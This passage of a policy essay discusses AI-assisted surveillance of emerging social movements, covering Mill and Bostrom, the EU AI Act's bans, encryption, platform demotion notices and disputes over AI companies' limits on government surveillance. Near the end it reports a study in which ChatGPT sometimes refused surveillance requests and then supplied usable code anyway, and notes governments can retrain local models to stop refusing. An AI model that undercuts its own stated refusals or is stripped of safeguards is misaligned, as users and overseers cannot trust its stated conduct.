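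Even if officials used a surveillance system only against bombers, it would record everything else. Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, since the warning before a catastrophe might be only hours or days. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". This happened on a small scale when the Nazis inherited the Berlin police's lists of gay men. As one safeguard, Bostrom proposes requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system can operate.

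He also describes narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would cover only some of the threats, but they endanger moral reform much less because they don't require reading the public's messages.

Governments can also use early warnings to address grievances instead of arresting people. The EMBERS team argued that forecasts of unrest could help governments decide which grievances to deal with first, which is plausible for something like a rise in bus fares. The evidence from China is mixed. County governments answered requests more often when the writer threatened a protest, but welfare spending grew more slowly where police surveillance expanded. Moral reformers would probably benefit less, because they often object to something that neither the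 government nor most of the public considers a problem.

### Telling a dangerous movement from a reform movement

Mill thought nobody could be trusted to decide that an opinion was wrong and silence it. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote in *On Liberty*. He gave the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise and kind ruler who persecuted Christians because he believed they would tear society apart.

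Mill also considered the objection that governments must act on fallible judgments, for example when they levy taxes or go to war. He replied that we are entitled to act on a belief only because other people have been free to refute it. On this view, police may act on their belief that a sect is about to release nerve gas, but they may not stop people from arguing that the sect is right, because that would protect the police's belief from correction.

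One possible rule is to judge movements by their conduct instead of their aims. Mill said that someone may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but may deserve punishment for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The US Supreme Court set a similar rule in a 1969 case about a Ku Klux Klan leader. The government may punish people for advocating force only if they mean to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

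Judging a movement by its aims is risky even when the judges are careful. Germany allows its Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to destroy democracy. In 2017 the court found that the far-right NPD had such aims but refused to ban it because it was too weak to achieve them. This is almost the opposite of early suppression, since a party can be banned only once it is strong enough that it might succeed. The rule protects small groups well, but it prevents the state from stopping a dangerous one when that would be easiest.

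A test based on conduct also suits AI better, because buying chemicals or drawing up a list of targets may leave records for a detector to find.

The test has to be about violence, not lawbreaking. Gay Americans once broke the law by having sex, and other people broke it by sheltering escaped slaves. Even a test limited to violence would have caught some people whose causes are now widely seen as just. John Brown attacked a federal armoury in 1859 to start a slave revolt, British suffragettes planted bombs, and the rebels who founded Haiti had no lawful way to end their enslavement. A free society can stop a raid like Brown's while leaving peaceful abolitionists alone, but a slave society couldn't apply the test fairly because its law allowed slaveholders' violence.

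The documented American cases are simpler. The Philadelphia analysts who listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a warning sign failed the conduct test because they had no specific information about a planned attack. In Florida, a list of the cities that would hold DeFlock events gave police little information about who was damaging the cameras.

### Which mistake is worse

An authority that can't tell what kind of movement it has found has to ask which mistake would do more harm. It can usually still oppose a dangerous movement later, with better evidence, but if it crushes a good one, people may never learn what they lost.

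The authority also learns much less from the second mistake. Everybody finds out when a group it spared turns violent, but once it suppresses a group, it never sees what the group would have done, so it can go on believing that its detector works. Facebook's task force had this problem when it took the Patriot Party's failure to spread as a success.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an authority finds 1,000 small radical groups. One will end in mass killing and five will bring about good reforms, but the authority can't tell which is which. If it waits, it still has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the killers later, so suppressing all 1,000 groups now would prevent a tenth of a mass killing on average, but would also prevent five good reforms. That would be worthwhile only if a mass killing were more than 50 times as bad as losing a reform, even before counting the harm to the other 994 groups.

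The calculation changes when a dangerous group can't be stopped later. If the one dangerous group is engineering a plague that nobody could contain after its release, suppressing all the groups would prevent an entire mass killing, and the 50 in the example drops to 5. Some political movements are dangerous in the same way. Within months of taking power, the Nazis destroyed the organisations that might have opposed them, and a movement that achieved value lock-in would leave nobody able to oppose it.

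The other half of the argument is also weakened by the fact that people often rediscover suppressed ideas. A reform that comes 40 years late is a terrible loss for those who needed it, but a smaller one than if it never came. Better detection would make rediscovered ideas less likely to succeed, so this reply would become weaker as the technology improved.

The asymmetry is therefore a reason to leave alone a movement that has to persuade people in public for years, since its opponents will have plenty of time to respond. It is little reason to protect a few people acquiring a weapon, who don't deserve protection anyway.

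### What the law forbids

Legislators could write some of these distinctions into law, and the EU has gone further than most. Its AI Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine offenders since August 2025. Three of the bans are most relevant to emerging social movements.

- Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can seek it within 24 hours.
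- Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human's assessment that rests on facts linked to a crime.
- Nobody may use AI to infer someone's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from their face or other biometric data.

The third ban doesn't cover inferring the same things from what people write, which language models do well. The act also exempts national security, so an intelligence agency could build much of what the act forbids the police. Facial recognition on recorded footage falls under looser rules for high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

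In Europe, police would probably have broken the law if they had scanned a whole student protest as the van in Delhi did. The EU's AI Act would not have applied to the Henan health codes, which needed only a database. It might not have covered Xinjiang's police platform either, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, and the government would have claimed the national security exemption.

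The AI Act's most direct test on a moral question has been in Hungary. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended a banned one. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which the act allows live facial recognition, but police who compare photographs with a database afterwards can argue that the act's ban on live use doesn't apply to them. That June more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police then said they wouldn't punish those who took part, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the act.

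Rules that rely on human judgment can also fail in practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, including British police vans with live facial recognition and the number-plate cameras that DeFlock opposes. It finds that operators often don't follow the procedures meant to provide human oversight, and that systems run by security and military bodies often escape formal oversight altogether.

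The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans. Its constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but agencies can often avoid this by buying data from brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have made it harder for agencies to buy phone location data to find out who attended a meeting. It wouldn't have affected the Philadelphia or DeFlock bulletins, which relied on public posts.

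In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress ban any police agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. One of its examples is from 2021, when the US Postal Service used AI tools to track narratives in right-leaning accounts' posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G phone masts, a movement few progressives would defend. The ban might have stopped that, but it probably wouldn't stop the State Department from checking student visa holders' accounts, because those checks concern particular people and the department isn't mainly a police agency.

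Courts could also refuse to admit the results as evidence. In 2024 Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* documented how prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas use evidence from indiscriminate surveillance of protests, often without explaining how the police got it. It recommends safeguards that would keep unlawfully gathered evidence out of trials and let defendants challenge the rest. These might have helped the four Colombian activists. But early suppression seldom needs a trial, and the safeguards would not help people whom the police harass but never charge.

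### Encryption and notice of demotion

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so its protection doesn't depend on anyone's restraint. It would defeat the simplest version of Amodei's scenario, in which an AI reads everybody's communications. But it doesn't hide who is talking to whom, or protect a group with an informer in it. Police can also read an open WhatsApp group by joining it, even though WhatsApp encrypts its messages. Bostrom points out that authorities who could see everyone's screens wouldn't need to break the encryption.

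Democracies have also been pushing against encryption. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. Officials want such access partly to catch terrorists and child abusers, and encryption would have hidden Aum's messages as well as a reformer's. Even when messages are encrypted, police can investigate a group through its purchases, premises and former members.

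An encrypted app can't help a movement trying to reach strangers on a public platform. The most useful rule there is probably disclosure. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms that remove or demote a post as illegal or against their rules to tell the user and explain why. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court found that X, formerly Twitter, had broken the act by hiding the researcher Danny Mekić's account from other users without properly explaining why.

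If this rule had existed in April 2021, Facebook would have found it much harder to demote Querdenken in secret, because people who received notices could have appealed or complained in public. The notices would also have helped the dangerous part of the movement, just as the ban on Stop the Steal gave its founders publicity. A company can avoid sending notices by changing how it ranks posts in general, without finding that any particular post broke a rule. A limit that slows every viral post, whatever it says, would not need notices because it singles nobody out.

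### What AI developers refuse to do

AI companies can also refuse to let customers use their products against dissent. Anthropic tested this in 2026 in a dispute with the US defence department.

The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these "scattered, individually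 innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the label could lawfully affect only the use of Claude in the department's contracts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government.

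Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington a month later. The judges upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

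The majority in Washington reasonably argued that elected leaders, not a company, should weigh the risks of national defence. A company that can refuse to help a government spy on reformers could also refuse to help the reformers. But Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the department from doing anything the law allowed, because the department could buy from another supplier.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 February that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. After criticism, it added a ban on domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using data the department had bought. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which would have left bought data available.

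The new clause forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what this means for Americans whose records turn up incidentally in a large dataset. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out that American governments have previously stretched what counts as technically legal to cover sweeping surveillance.

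OpenAI has one advantage in enforcing its limits, because it runs the models in the cloud and uses its own classifiers to check whether the department is crossing the agreed lines. Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. If an official had asked Claude to map a lawful movement using purchased data, Anthropic might never have found out.

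Neither company's limit would have changed much in the cases documented so far. Both limits protect only Americans, and Anthropic's rules allowed the defence department to analyse foreign intelligence. The fusion centres that watched opponents of data centres and cameras belong to the police, not the defence department, and apparently didn't need AI.

A model can also refuse a request itself, which would restore a little of the protection that people have provided by refusing orders. At present that protection is weak. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* reports that in tests in spring 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of 110 surveillance-related requests, including 33 of the 55 made in plain language with no attempt to get around its safeguards. It helped with 12 of 15 requests about planning surveillance infrastructure but only 8 of 18 about disinformation and censorship. In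 a few cases it refused and then supplied usable code anyway.

These figures cover only requests the researchers chose, so they don't show how often ChatGPT would help a typical user. Many of the requests also have lawful versions. A railway company planning cameras for a station needs much the same advice as a police force planning to watch a square, so a model strict enough to refuse the police would often refuse the railway company too.

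Companies can sometimes catch misuse that their models don't refuse, as OpenAI did when it banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests. But a government that runs a freely available model on its own computers avoids that check, and can also retrain the model to stop refusing.
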